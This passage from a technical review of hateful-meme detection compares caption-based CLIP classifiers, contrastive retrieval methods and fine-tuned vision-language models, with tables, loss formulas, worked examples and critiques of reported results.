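The table shows accuracy averaged over ten runs, without web entities or FairFace labels. It separates the effect of a better captioner from that of the extra questions.

| Description given to PromptHate | Hateful Memes (development) | HarMeme | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap caption | 67.8 | 79.4 | 68.1 |
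| BLIP-2's general description | 70.1 | 80.1 | 72.8 |
| the same, plus answers about targets | 72.3 | 83.3 | 73.1 |

On the Hateful Memes dataset, about half the gain came from replacing the captioner and half from the questions. On MAMI, the questions added almost nothing. The researchers think this is because all its memes concern women, so a general description probably already mentions the person's gender.

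With these answers and no paid labels, PromptHate reached an AUROC of 80.9, close to the 81.5 it reached with the labels alone. With both, it reached 83.6. But the method still infers race and religion from appearance. In one example, BLIP-2 gave "islamic" as a person's country. In another, the detector flagged a harmless meme after BLIP-2 described the man in it as Muslim. Cao and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned to associate Muslims with hate during training.

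Burbi and colleagues' ISSUES system uses a network to convert CLIP's image vector into a pseudo-word, a vector in the format that CLIP's text encoder uses for real words. The system places the pseudo-word after "a photo of" and adds the meme's text, so the text encoder processes the picture and the words together. A pseudo-word can carry visual details that a short caption would omit, but a moderator can't read it.

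Burbi and colleagues started from Hate-CLIPper and added one change at a time. The scores are for the unseen test set.

| System | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-CLIPper | 77.2 | 84.4 |
| with a more flexible fusion network | 77.8 | 84.7 |
| with training in two stages as well | 77.6 | 85.1 |
| with the pseudo-word as well (ISSUES) | 77.7 | 85.5 |

The pseudo-word added about half a point of AUROC and almost nothing to accuracy. The three changes together corrected a net 11 of 2,000 memes. On HarMeme, ISSUES had a higher AUROC than Hate-CLIPper (92.8 against 91.9) but a lower accuracy (81.6% against 83.9%). The pseudo-word helped much more when added to the text encoder alone, raising its AUROC by 20 points to 83.3. But that is only two points above CLIP's image encoder by itself, so most of the gain came from information the rest of the system already had.

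### Separating a meme from its confounders

A hateful meme and its confounder share either their text or their picture, so CLIP gives them similar vectors. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, measured this with cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing the same way. For three hateful memes, Hate-CLIPper's vectors had similarities between 0.70 and 0.91 with those of their confounders. It gave the hateful memes scores of 0.45, 0.04 and 0.39, and so classified them all as harmless.

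Their method, RGCL, adds a loss that moves such pairs apart. A trainable network takes Hate-CLIPper's combined vector for each meme and produces a new vector, $g$. After every pass through the training data, the program stores the new vectors of all the training memes with their labels. For each meme it then finds:

- the most similar meme with the same label, which the researchers call a pseudo-gold positive
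- the most similar meme with the opposite label, called a hard negative, which is often a confounder
- every meme with the opposite label among the 64 it is processing at that moment, called in-batch negatives

With $g^+$ for the vector of the positive and $G^-$ for the set of all the negatives, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RGCL}} = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(g,\,g^+)}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(g,\,g^+)} + \sum_{g' \in G^-} e^{\,\text{sim}(g,\,g')}}$$

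The loss falls as the meme becomes more similar to the positive example and less similar to the negative examples. The program adds this loss to cross-entropy with equal weight.

Suppose the skunk meme has three comparison memes, with similarities like these before and after training:

| Compared with the skunk meme | Role | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| another mean meme about a bad smell | positive | 0.8 | 0.9 |
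| roses with the same sentence | hard negative | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| an unrelated harmless meme | in-batch negative | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Before training, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{0.8}+e^{0.9}+e^{0.1}} = -\log\frac{2.23}{2.23+2.46+1.11} = 0.96$$

and afterwards it is 0.43. The formula pushes each negative away with a force equal to its share of the denominator. At the start, that share is 0.42 for the roses and 0.19 for the unrelated meme, so training concentrates on the confounder. The real confounders moved about as far as the roses do here. After training, their similarities to the three hateful memes ranged from −0.57 to −1.00, and all three hateful memes scored above 0.99.

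Mei and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on the seen test set:

| Training | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-CLIPper with cross-entropy only | 85.5 | 76.0 |
| with the new loss, without retrieved examples | 85.5 | 76.8 |
| with retrieved positives only | 86.1 | 77.1 |
| with retrieved hard negatives only | 86.0 | 77.3 |
| with both | 87.0 | 78.8 |

All of the AUROC gain depends on the retrieved examples, and using both kinds works better than using either alone. With both, the gain is 1.5 points, well above the standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. Retrieving a second hard negative lowered AUROC to 85.9. The method also improved four other pairs of encoders, by 1.2 to 4.4 points.

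The improvement on confounders themselves was measured on less data. Accuracy on 24 confounder memes from the development set rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, a gain of four memes. The researchers had also used the development set to choose the training settings.

The program can also classify a new meme by a weighted vote of the ten training memes whose stored vectors are most similar to its own. It adds up their similarities, counting hateful memes as positive and harmless ones as negative, and a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the sum into a score. For example, with three neighbours, two hateful with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 and one harmless with 0.8, the sum is 0.7 and the score is 0.67. On the seen test set, voting reached an AUROC of 86.7, almost the same as the ordinary classifier's.

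A moderator can update a system like this by storing new labelled memes, without retraining. Mei and colleagues simulated this by training on HarMeme, then storing the Hateful Memes training set for the vote. AUROC was 66.6, well above the 54.4 for Hate-CLIPper trained without the new loss, but 20 points below a system trained on Hateful Memes. Training takes about 30 minutes on one graphics card, so a platform that already has thousands of labelled memes would do better to retrain. Voting makes more sense as a stopgap when a new kind of meme appears and only a few examples exist.

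### TRACE

*TRACE* (Koushik, Treharne and colleagues, 2026) combines captions with partial fine-tuning of CLIP. It first runs two models that list and locate the objects in a meme. Two large VLMs, InternVL-2.5-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then each use this list to write a caption. They are prompted to identify any group the meme refers to and describe how the text and image convey mockery or contempt.

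The program chooses the text input from the meme's own text and the two captions. CLIP's text encoder turns each into a vector, and a small network, the caption scorer, gives each a score. The program converts the scores into probabilities and selects one candidate, adding random noise during training so that it tries different ones. For a meme comparing a woman to a dishwasher, the original text scored −4.3, InternVL's caption 5.9 and Gemini's 9.9. The probabilities were about 0, 0.02 and 0.98, so the program selected Gemini's caption, the only candidate that stated the comparison outright. Attention then updates the image vector with information from the selected text, and the text vector with information from the image. A final classifier predicts whether the meme is hateful.

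Koushik and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen and fine-tuned only the last layers of the text encoder. These are the accuracies on the seen test set:

| Encoders | Total weights | Last layer tuned | Last four layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 74.3 | 76.4 |
| SigLIP2 | 882 million | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 with a multilingual text encoder | 1.1 billion | 77.4 | 80.7 |

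Tuning four layers instead of one added about two to three points, and tuning a fifth did not help. Changing the encoders had a larger effect. With ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP that Hate-CLIPper and RGCL use, TRACE scores 76.4%, below RGCL's 78.8%, so TRACE's lead may come mostly from its larger encoders.

However, the paper's significance test is inconsistent with this table. In the test, the largest version correctly classified 93 memes that the ViT-L/14 version got wrong, and the reverse was true for 90, a net difference of three memes out of 1,000. The table implies a difference of 43, so the two sets of figures cannot describe the same pair of runs.

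Koushik and colleagues credit the caption scorer with much of the improvement, but they did not test TRACE without it. Their paper is also unclear about the extra loss that trains the scorer. The printed formula uses the sum of the selection probabilities, which is always 1, so the loss would be zero for every hateful meme and infinite for every harmless one. The text describes a loss computed from the raw caption scores, which would work. The released code is a better guide than the printed formula for rebuilding the system.

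On MultiOFF, TRACE's accuracy of 67.8% is one meme better than RGCL's 67.1%, in a test set of 149.

TRACE lets a moderator read the selected caption, which is the text the classifier received. But the method also relies on a large VLM for part of the classification, because a caption saying that a meme mocks a group nearly determines the label. In one case, the scorer selected a caption that described a harmless meme as a joke about disability, and the system classified the meme as hateful.

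### When a compact classifier is the better choice

The main advantage of a compact classifier is that it takes less compute to train. RGCL has about 5 million trainable weights and can be trained on a single consumer graphics card. Its developers also fine-tuned LLaVA, an open large VLM with 13 billion weights, which took four hours on four data-centre cards. LLaVA had an AUROC of 85.3 on the seen test set, against RGCL's 87.0. Mei and colleagues (2025) found that RGCL matched or beat three large VLMs with ordinary fine-tuning on five of six datasets. The large models clearly outperformed RGCL only with the more elaborate RA-HMD method.

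Speed depends on whether the system writes captions. TRACE takes about 8 seconds per meme, 5.5 of them for finding objects and writing captions. At that rate, one machine would need about 93 days to process a million memes. TRACE trains few parameters, but running it takes a lot of computation. Hate-CLIPper and RGCL run only CLIP and a few small layers, so they are better suited to screening every post.

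These classifiers also give every meme a score, so a moderator can rank memes and adjust the threshold. The score is not a reliable probability. In Mei and colleagues' three triplets, RGCL's scores were all either above 0.99 or 0.000 to three decimals. Scores this extreme can still rank memes well, but a score of 0.99 does not mean that 99% of memes with that score are hateful.

Compact classifiers do badly on kinds of memes they were not trained on. RGCL's ordinary classifier, trained on HarMeme and tested on the Hateful Memes dataset, had an AUROC of 59.4 and an accuracy of 50.9%, about the same as guessing. A larger model does not fix this by itself. LLaVA, fine-tuned on the same memes, had an AUROC of 56.3.

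## Using a large vision-language model

Unlike compact classifiers such as RGCL, a large VLM can classify memes without training on labelled ones and can explain its answers. On the Hateful Memes dataset, though, prompted models have mostly been less accurate than RGCL, and ordinary fine-tuning makes a large VLM only about as accurate. Researchers have therefore looked for better prompts and training methods.

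### What a prompt contains

A typical prompt contains the meme's image, its overlaid text, a question and instructions for formatting the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues told each model that it was a content moderator and asked for a label and a brief reason. Their sample answer, which showed the required layout, was "non-hateful" and may have nudged the models towards that label.

The wording of the prompt can change accuracy considerably. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o two prompts in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, the retitled final version of their paper on fine-tuning. One asked whether the meme contained hateful content or any social abuse. The other described the model as an expert on abuse in memes, named what to look for in each dataset (misogyny for MAMI, for example) and asked for "yes" or "no". The longer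 prompt raised accuracy from 66.4% to 71.3% on the Hateful Memes dataset and by 4.5 to 11.5 points on four of the five others. On MultiOFF, the model classified about four fewer memes correctly with the longer prompt.

Both prompts mention hateful content, so naming the right category cannot explain the gain on the Hateful Memes dataset. One possible reason for the gain is that "any social abuse" covers much more than the dataset's definition of hate.

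Naming the category in the prompt seems to matter on some datasets. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, without fine-tuning it. Their macro-F1 scores were almost the same on the Hateful Memes dataset, at 59.8 and 60.2 respectively, but differed widely on MAMI (63.4 and 47.3) and PrideMM (65.2 and 51.1). *Learn Before You Judge* used the question "Is it hateful?" on every dataset, although MAMI's labels mark misogyny. A prompted model's low score may therefore be due more to the question than to the model.

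### Turning an answer into a score

Before writing each token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. To get a score for a meme, a program can take the logits for "yes" and "no" and convert them into a probability:

$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

With logits of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the score is 0.73.

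If the model explains before it answers, the score also depends on the explanation it happened to write. For the skunk meme, an explanation that mentions the skunk's smell might lead to a score of 0.95, while one that describes a compliment and a cute animal might lead to 0.1. Averaging the scores from several sampled explanations gives a more stable score, but requires running the model several times per meme.

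### Labelled examples in the prompt

Mei, Chen and colleagues found that including a few solved examples in the prompt, which improves language models on many tasks, gave almost no benefit on the Hateful Memes dataset. With four labelled memes in the prompt, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B rose only from 63.2% to 63.8%, and its AUROC fell from 71.9 to 71.5. Adding more examples did not help consistently either.

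On some other datasets, the examples changed the model's classifications a great deal without improving its ranking of memes. On MAMI, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 66.1% while AUROC fell from 76.2 to 73.4. On Harm-P, accuracy stayed at about 55.5%, but the F1 score of the harmful class rose from 22.9 to 65.2. Mei, Chen and colleagues credit a better balance between precision and recall, but the figures imply that the model flagged roughly 30 of the 355 test memes as harmful without examples and roughly 280 with them, while making about as many mistakes.

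Examples can also mislead a model on a single meme. Chowdhury and colleagues showed LLaVA-7B a photograph of Nazi soldiers with a joke about the Holocaust. Without examples, the model recognised the soldiers and labelled the meme hateful. With three examples, none of which had similar imagery, it described the image as a black-and-white photo of people and labelled the meme non-hateful. This is one case with an old model, but it fits the broader pattern that a few examples can't represent the variety of hateful memes.

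### Step-by-step prompts and agent systems

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason in words before it answers. Without fine-tuning, its effect is mixed. In Mei, Sun and colleagues' tests, asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B for an explanation first raised macro-F1 on the Hateful Memes dataset from 59.8 to 65.9, left it about the same on MAMI, and lowered it on PrideMM from 65.2 to 59.4. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B did worse with explanations on all three datasets.

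More structured reasoning may help with confounders. *SAFE-MEME* (Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty, 2024) broke the reasoning into questions and answers. The system beat the best open baseline by 2% on a collection of ordinary memes and by 4.7% on a collection of confounders.

Agent systems go further and split the work into several model calls. These four need no fine-tuning:

- LoReHM retrieves similar memes and has the model reflect on earlier mistakes.
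- MIND retrieves similar memes without labels, and several copies of the model argue over the verdict.
- U-CoT+ uses a VLM to turn the meme into text. A language model that never receives the image then judges the text, following reasoning instructions that people wrote.
- ALARM contrasts pairs of memes, summarises what distinguishes them, and uses the summary when judging new ones.

Xu and colleagues collected the developers' published accuracies. The last row is their own result for a much smaller model after ordinary fine-tuning.

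| Method | Model that judges the memes | Hateful Memes | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReHM | LLaVA, 34 billion weights | 65.6 | 75.4 |
| MIND | LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion | 66.4 | 73.6 |
| U-CoT+ | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 72.5 | 79.9 |
| ALARM | Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 75.8 | 81.3 |
| Fine-tuning with direct answers | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 75.6 | 78.9 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that training for the task matters more than model size. That holds on the Hateful Memes dataset, where a fine-tuned model with a tenth of the weights matched ALARM. On MAMI, however, both U-CoT+ and ALARM beat plain fine-tuning, so a platform with few labelled memes has some reason to consider them. The comparison leaves out how each underlying model does with a plain prompt, so one can't tell how much of ALARM's lead over LoReHM comes from its method and how much from using a newer model with twice the weights.

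Other systems generate arguments for both verdicts. In the original version of *EXPLAINHM++* (2025), large VLMs debated by writing arguments that a meme was harmful and that it was harmless, and a smaller model then decided. In *EVL-MCoT*, Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026) had a large VLM write several explanations of why each meme was hateful and several of why it was benign, then trained a compact classifier to compare these texts with the image.

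In their tests, AUROC on the seen test set rose with the number of explanations. It was 69.7 with one explanation for each verdict, 77.8 with three for one verdict and one for the other, and 79.3 with three for each. Even the best result is well below the 87.0 of RGCL, which needs no generated text. A large VLM can easily write a fluent case for either verdict, so the explanations may add little evidence about which verdict is right.

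### When a closed model refuses

Companies that sell access to their models often filter harmful content, and a hateful meme can trigger the filter. Mei, Sun and colleagues left OpenAI's o-series reasoning models out of their baselines because the company's server blocked more than 30% of the requests. Xu and colleagues also excluded closed models because of the filters.

Refusals make accuracy hard to interpret. If researchers drop the refused memes, the score probably leaves out many of the most openly hateful ones. If they count every refusal as an error, a model that refuses 30% of the memes cannot exceed 70% accuracy. They could instead count each refusal as a "hateful" verdict, but filters may also react to harmless memes that mention a sensitive subject. A paper that reports a closed model's accuracy should therefore give the number of refusals and the rule for counting them.

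Filters differ between companies and change over time, so the 30% rate does not apply generally. A platform that relies on a closed model needs another way to judge memes for which the model returns no answer.

### RA-HMD's two training stages

Plain fine-tuning of a large VLM trains it to produce the right label as its next token. Qwen2-VL-7B reached an AUROC of 86.3 and an accuracy of 78.6% this way on the seen test set, about the same as RGCL. Mei, Chen and colleagues raised the same model's scores to 91.1 and 82.1% with their method, RA-HMD.

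A large VLM processes a meme and a prompt and produces a vector for the last token, called the last hidden state. The model's final layer turns this vector into probabilities for the next token. RA-HMD keeps that layer but also feeds the hidden state to a small network, which converts it into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A simple classifier then turns that vector into a score.

When the team trained the last hidden state itself for classification and retrieval, accuracy reached about 77%, but the model could no longer write coherent text. The second route avoids this by using a separate vector for classification, which leaves the original hidden state usable for generating text.

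In stage 1, the program trains both routes together. The loss is the sum of the usual next-token loss, which rewards writing "hateful" or "benign" correctly, and the classifier's cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stage 1}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LR}}$$

The large model's own weights stay frozen. The program trains small matrices that it adds to them, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

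In stage 2, the program freezes the whole large model and trains only the small network and the classifier. It keeps the cross-entropy loss and adds RGCL's loss for separating similar memes with opposite labels. It leaves out the in-batch negatives because they slightly lowered the scores here.

Skipping or merging the stages shows what each contributes:

| Training of Qwen2-VL-7B | AUROC | Accuracy |
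|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.3 | 78.6 |
| Stage 1 only | 90.2 | 81.4 |
| Stage 2 only | 84.4 | 74.2 |
| All losses at once | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| Stage 1, then stage 2 | 91.1 | 82.1 |

Most of the gain comes from stage 1, which differs from plain fine-tuning mainly in its extra classifier. Stage 2 adds 0.9 points of AUROC and corrects about seven of the 1,000 memes. Merging the stages gives worse results, probably because the program then rearranges the vectors while the model that produces them is still changing.

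RA-HMD can also classify by the same weighted nearest-neighbour vote as RGCL, with 20 neighbours instead of ten. The vote does better than RA-HMD's classifier on memes from a dataset the model was not trained on, but not on memes from the dataset it was trained on, where the vote's AUROC is 90.8 and the classifier's is 91.1.

Training takes about four hours on one consumer graphics card and costs less than a dollar, which is cheap for a model of this size. Stage 2 takes only ten minutes of that, because the program computes each meme's hidden state once and reuses it. A single model trained on all six datasets was about as accurate on each as a model trained on that dataset alone.

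Plain fine-tuning also slightly reduced the model's general abilities. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B on GQA, a test of questions about pictures, fell from 60.4% to 57.0% after plain fine-tuning on memes. With RA-HMD, it was 60.1%. The loss matters if a platform wants the same model to explain memes or answer a moderator's questions.

### Answering directly or explaining first

A model trained to explain before it answers could give moderators a reason with each verdict, and reasoning might also make the verdicts better. Several experiments have found the opposite for the verdicts. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL in two ways, training one copy to answer "yes" or "no" at once and another to write an explanation and then the answer. These are the accuracies:

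| Model | Trained to | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | explain first | 67.0 | 69.7 | 66.9 |
| | answer directly | 72.2 | 77.5 | 74.4 |
| 7 billion weights | explain first | 72.0 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| | answer directly | 75.6 | 78.9 | 77.7 |

Some of these gaps are small given the size of the test sets, but all six are in the same direction. Xu and colleagues attribute them to interference between two tasks the model learns at the same time.

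The way the training loss is computed makes that plausible. Fine-tuning penalises errors on every token of the target text. If the target is just "yes", the whole loss depends on the verdict, but if a 100-token explanation comes first, the verdict is only about one token in a hundred, and training mostly teaches the model to imitate the explanation's wording.

The way the explanations were written may also matter, because GPT-4o had the correct label in its prompt when it wrote them. An explanation that begins by describing an attack on a religious group reveals the label, so during training the model can learn to infer the label from the explanation. On a new meme, the model has to write the explanation itself, and if the explanation is wrong, the label will be too. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly.

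*SGoT-R1* (Wang, Su and colleagues, AAAI 2026) simulates social media users from ten occupational groups. Each simulated user works out what the parts of a meme show, how they relate, what stance they express and what metaphor they imply, in that order. In one example, a single model interpreted a meme likening men to puppies as a compliment about cuteness, while most of the simulated users interpreted it as mockery.

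A program grouped similar interpretations, and a language model summarised each group. Wang, Su and colleagues then fine-tuned one model to write out the combined reasoning followed by the label. They report a gain of 8.9% over earlier systems on the Hateful Memes dataset. In training, the label has its own loss term, weighted equally with the average loss over the whole reasoning text. The instructions to the simulated users do not include the correct label. The main comparison is with other systems, so it can't show whether the same model would do better or worse without writing out the reasoning first.

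### Rewarding explanations with reinforcement learning

Mei, Sun and colleagues agree with Xu and colleagues that ordinary training to explain before giving a verdict does not improve detection. In their tests, the 7B model had a macro-F1 of 75.0 with direct answers and 74.5 after standard reinforcement learning on explanations. For the 3B model, the scores were 71.9 and 63.4. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they propose a remedy, ExPO-HM, that keeps explanation and verdict together but changes how the model learns them.

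The standard method they started from is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training meme, the model writes several responses, each an explanation followed by a verdict. A program gives every response a reward $r$, and compares it with the group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely.

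Suppose the model writes four responses to the skunk meme, and each can earn 1 point for the right format and 1 for the right verdict. All four have the right format and two have the right verdict, so the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the values of $A$ are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If one of the two right responses explains the skunk's smell and the other claims that the sentence is rude by itself, both get $A = 1$, because the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the explanation.

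ExPO-HM first trains the model to pick the right entry from a policy manual, a prompt that lists types of attack or target groups with descriptions from the dataset's guidelines. Reinforcement learning then starts with these detailed categories and adds simple hateful-or-not questions only in the second half. Mei, Sun and colleagues modelled this order on the training of human annotators.

The last change adds a reward that depends on how sure the model is of its verdict once it has written the explanation. The measure is entropy, which for two options is:

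$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the chosen verdict. Entropy is near 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is undecided. With the paper's settings, the extra reward works out as follows:

| Probability of the chosen verdict | Entropy | Extra reward if right | Extra reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

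A wrong answer can earn the bonus if the model was unsure, but it still loses the full point for the verdict, so the model never gains by guessing wrong on purpose. The bonus is based on the idea that a good explanation should make the model sure of its verdict, while a poor one should leave it unsure.

Adding the changes one after another to the 7B model gave these results on the Hateful Memes dataset. A language model assigned the explanation score, from 0 to 10, by comparing the 7B model's explanations with human ones.

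| Training | Macro-F1, hateful or not | F1, type of attack | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 5.2 |
| with the policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 5.6 |
| with detailed categories first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 5.8 |
| with the confidence reward | 81.1 | 75.6 | 6.2 |

The manual helped most with naming the type of attack, and the confidence reward helped most with deciding whether a meme was hateful. Starting with detailed categories also lengthened the average response to the hateful-or-not question from 28 tokens to 52, which is still only two or three sentences.

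The choice of practice material affected how much the models gained from reinforcement learning. A model that practised only on hateful-or-not labels reached a macro-F1 of 73.5 after the full reinforcement learning, no better than a model with no practice. A model that practised with the manual reached 81.1, although the two practised models had been about equal before reinforcement learning.

ExPO-HM's 81.1 is clearly better than the direct baseline's 75.0, but that baseline had neither the manual nor reinforcement learning. The main comparison doesn't include a model that had both and answered directly, so the gain may come from learning what kinds of attack exist rather than from writing an explanation before each verdict.

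MemeReason, by Kmainasi and colleagues (2026), also trains on labelled responses first, then with GRPO. According to Xu and colleagues, it optimises the quality of the explanation together with the label, whereas ExPO-HM uses the model's certainty as a stand-in for quality. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) applies a similar combination to both hateful and propagandistic memes.

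Xu and colleagues list MemeReason at 81.2% accuracy on the Hateful Memes dataset, between plain fine-tuning and their own system. They also list a macro-F1 of 79.0 and a weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, of 81.0. These two figures would be identical on a test set with equally sized classes, so MemeReason seems to have been tested on different memes than the other systems. The figures fit the unseen test set, which is 37.5% hateful. MemeReason also starts from a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its rank is therefore weak evidence of whether its way of training explanations is better or worse.

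### Background facts from Wikipedia

Understanding a meme often takes knowledge that neither the picture nor the words supply. Chowdhury and colleagues found that all four of their models labelled a joke about a child with cancer as non-hateful because none of them identified the joke's subject. Xu and colleagues designed their method, ProKDA (September 2026), to teach a model such background knowledge before training it to classify memes.

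Two programs built on GPT-4o first prepare the material. One receives a training meme with its label and the group it attacks, and writes one or two search queries for Wikipedia. The other receives the meme, the label and the retrieved text, and explains what the meme's text conveys, what its picture conveys, and what they convey together. For the skunk meme, the query might be "skunk spray", and the explanation would be that the sentence praises someone's smell, that the picture shows an animal known for its foul spray, and that the compliment is sarcastic.

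Training then has three stages:

1. The model learns to write out the label, the target and the background for each training meme.
2. It learns to answer "yes" or "no" without an explanation.
3. It practises on borderline memes, the ones on which it was least confident after stage 2.

To find the borderline memes, the program runs the model on the whole training set and takes the higher of the "yes" and "no" probabilities as the model's confidence. For the 7B model, it selects memes with a confidence below 0.6. Most training memes are above 0.9 by then, so the selection is small. Training on all the memes in this stage often made the results worse.

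Stage 3 uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, a preferred one $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$. Here these are simply the correct answer and the opposite one. The loss compares the model's probabilities $\pi$ with those of a frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from before the stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l)}\right)$$

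Suppose the model gives a borderline meme a probability of 0.55 for the correct answer and 0.45 for the wrong one, and $\beta$ is 1. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.27 if training moves the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20. This stage excludes memes on which the model is confidently wrong. That may leave some errors uncorrected, but it also keeps out many mislabeled memes.

Xu and colleagues trained models with different combinations of stages and measured their accuracy on the Hateful Memes dataset:

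| Stages | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 63.4 |
| 1 | 68.5 | 74.7 |
| 2 | 72.2 | 75.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 76.5 | 81.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 76.2 | 80.4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 80.2 | 83.5 |

The 7B model's accuracy rises from 63.4% to 74.7% after the first stage, 81.9% after the second and 83.5% after the third. The gains from background learning and from the borderline practice in stage 3 overlap. Stage 3 adds 4.8 points to a model that skipped background learning but only 1.6 to one that had it. Background learning adds 6.3 points without stage 3 and 3.1 with it.

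Those 3.1 points cannot be attributed to Wikipedia alone, because the stage 1 material also contains the label, the group under attack and GPT-4o's interpretation of the meme, and the ablation does not remove the retrieved facts separately. Xu and colleagues also compared explanations for 100 hateful memes. Language models acting as judges preferred the Wikipedia-based explanations to ones GPT-4o wrote directly from the meme and its labels more than 80% of the time, and two human evaluators showed the same trend. Retrieval therefore appears to improve the explanations, but its separate effect on detection has not been measured.

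ProKDA retrieves no information when it classifies a new meme. Its search step needs the correct label, so it works only on training memes, and what the model learned from Wikipedia is fixed in its weights. The model would need new training to handle a meme about last week's news. RA-HMD's store of labelled memes is easier to update, but it supplies similar memes rather than facts.

The remaining errors also suggest that more background knowledge would not always help. ProKDA misclassified a meme that shows two people making soup and uses a word for an ingredient that is also an insult to people with intellectual disabilities. The model did not detect that the people had a disability, so knowledge about the insult could not help. Mei, Chen and colleagues found the same kind of failure in RA-HMD, which missed a swimmer's disability.

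ProKDA reached a macro-F1 of 83.4 on the Hateful Memes dataset, against 81.1 for ExPO-HM, and both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ProKDA answers directly and ExPO-HM explains first, which weakens the case that the order of answer and explanation decides the result. Both methods teach the model what is hateful about each training meme, not just whether it is hateful, and that seems to me the better explanation for why they beat models trained on labels alone.

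### Comparing explanations with HatReD

Accuracy does not measure the quality of a model's explanations, so researchers compare them with the human-written ones in HatReD, a dataset that Hee and colleagues published in 2023. These describe what makes each meme hateful and cover 3,228 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, 2,982 from the training set and 246 from the development set.

Xu and colleagues asked three master's students who had experience annotating hateful memes to rate explanations from 1 to 5, using HatReD as the reference. The table shows the average ratings for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's explanations at three points in its training.

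| Quality | Before training | After stage 1 | After all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 2.35 | 3.74 | 3.94 |
| Readable | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.79 |
| Sound | 2.14 | 3.51 | 3.67 |
| Persuasive | 2.39 | 3.82 | 4.06 |

The untrained model already wrote well but lacked a correct account of the meme. Most of the improvement came with the background material. The ratings still rose a little in the later stages, although these trained the model only on yes-or-no answers.

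ProKDA uses separate prompts for its verdict and its explanation, so the explanation can be accurate and still play no part in the verdict. ExPO-HM gives its explanation first, and human raters found that the verdict followed logically from it in every response they checked, compared with 96% for standard GRPO. The verdict can still be wrong, since a model that misreads a meme can reason consistently from that misreading. The same raters gave ExPO-HM's explanations 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, against 1.6 for the baseline.

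Most papers use a language model to judge explanations because human ratings are slow to collect, and the choice of judge affects the result. For the soundness of ProKDA's explanations, GPT-4o mini gave 4.23, GPT-5 gave 3.56 and the students gave 3.67. Scores are even harder to compare across papers. Mei, Chen and colleagues report 7.5 out of 10 for RA-HMD and 6.6 for plain fine-tuning, while Mei, Sun and colleagues report 5.5 for RA-HMD with a newer base model. The ordering within each paper is more informative. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred RA-HMD's explanation 61.5% of the time and the plainly fine-tuned model's explanation 24.7% of the time.

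HatReD contains explanations only for hateful memes, which limits what these scores can measure. If a model wrongly calls one of these memes harmless, its explanation will differ from the human one, so part of a low score repeats the classification error. A model that finds an attack in every meme is not penalized, because the collection has no harmless memes. Comparisons with HatReD therefore cannot detect persuasive explanations of attacks that aren't there, and these may be the most serious mistakes for a moderator.

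## Checking that the model really combines image and text

A detector can score well on a meme dataset without combining image and text. It may use only the words, match a test meme to a copy it saw in training, or react to the name of a group. The easiest way to check is to remove one of the inputs.

### Removing or swapping one input

Training a second detector on only the text or only the image shows how well a detector can do on the dataset with one input. Blanking one input to a detector that is already trained shows how much that detector relies on it.

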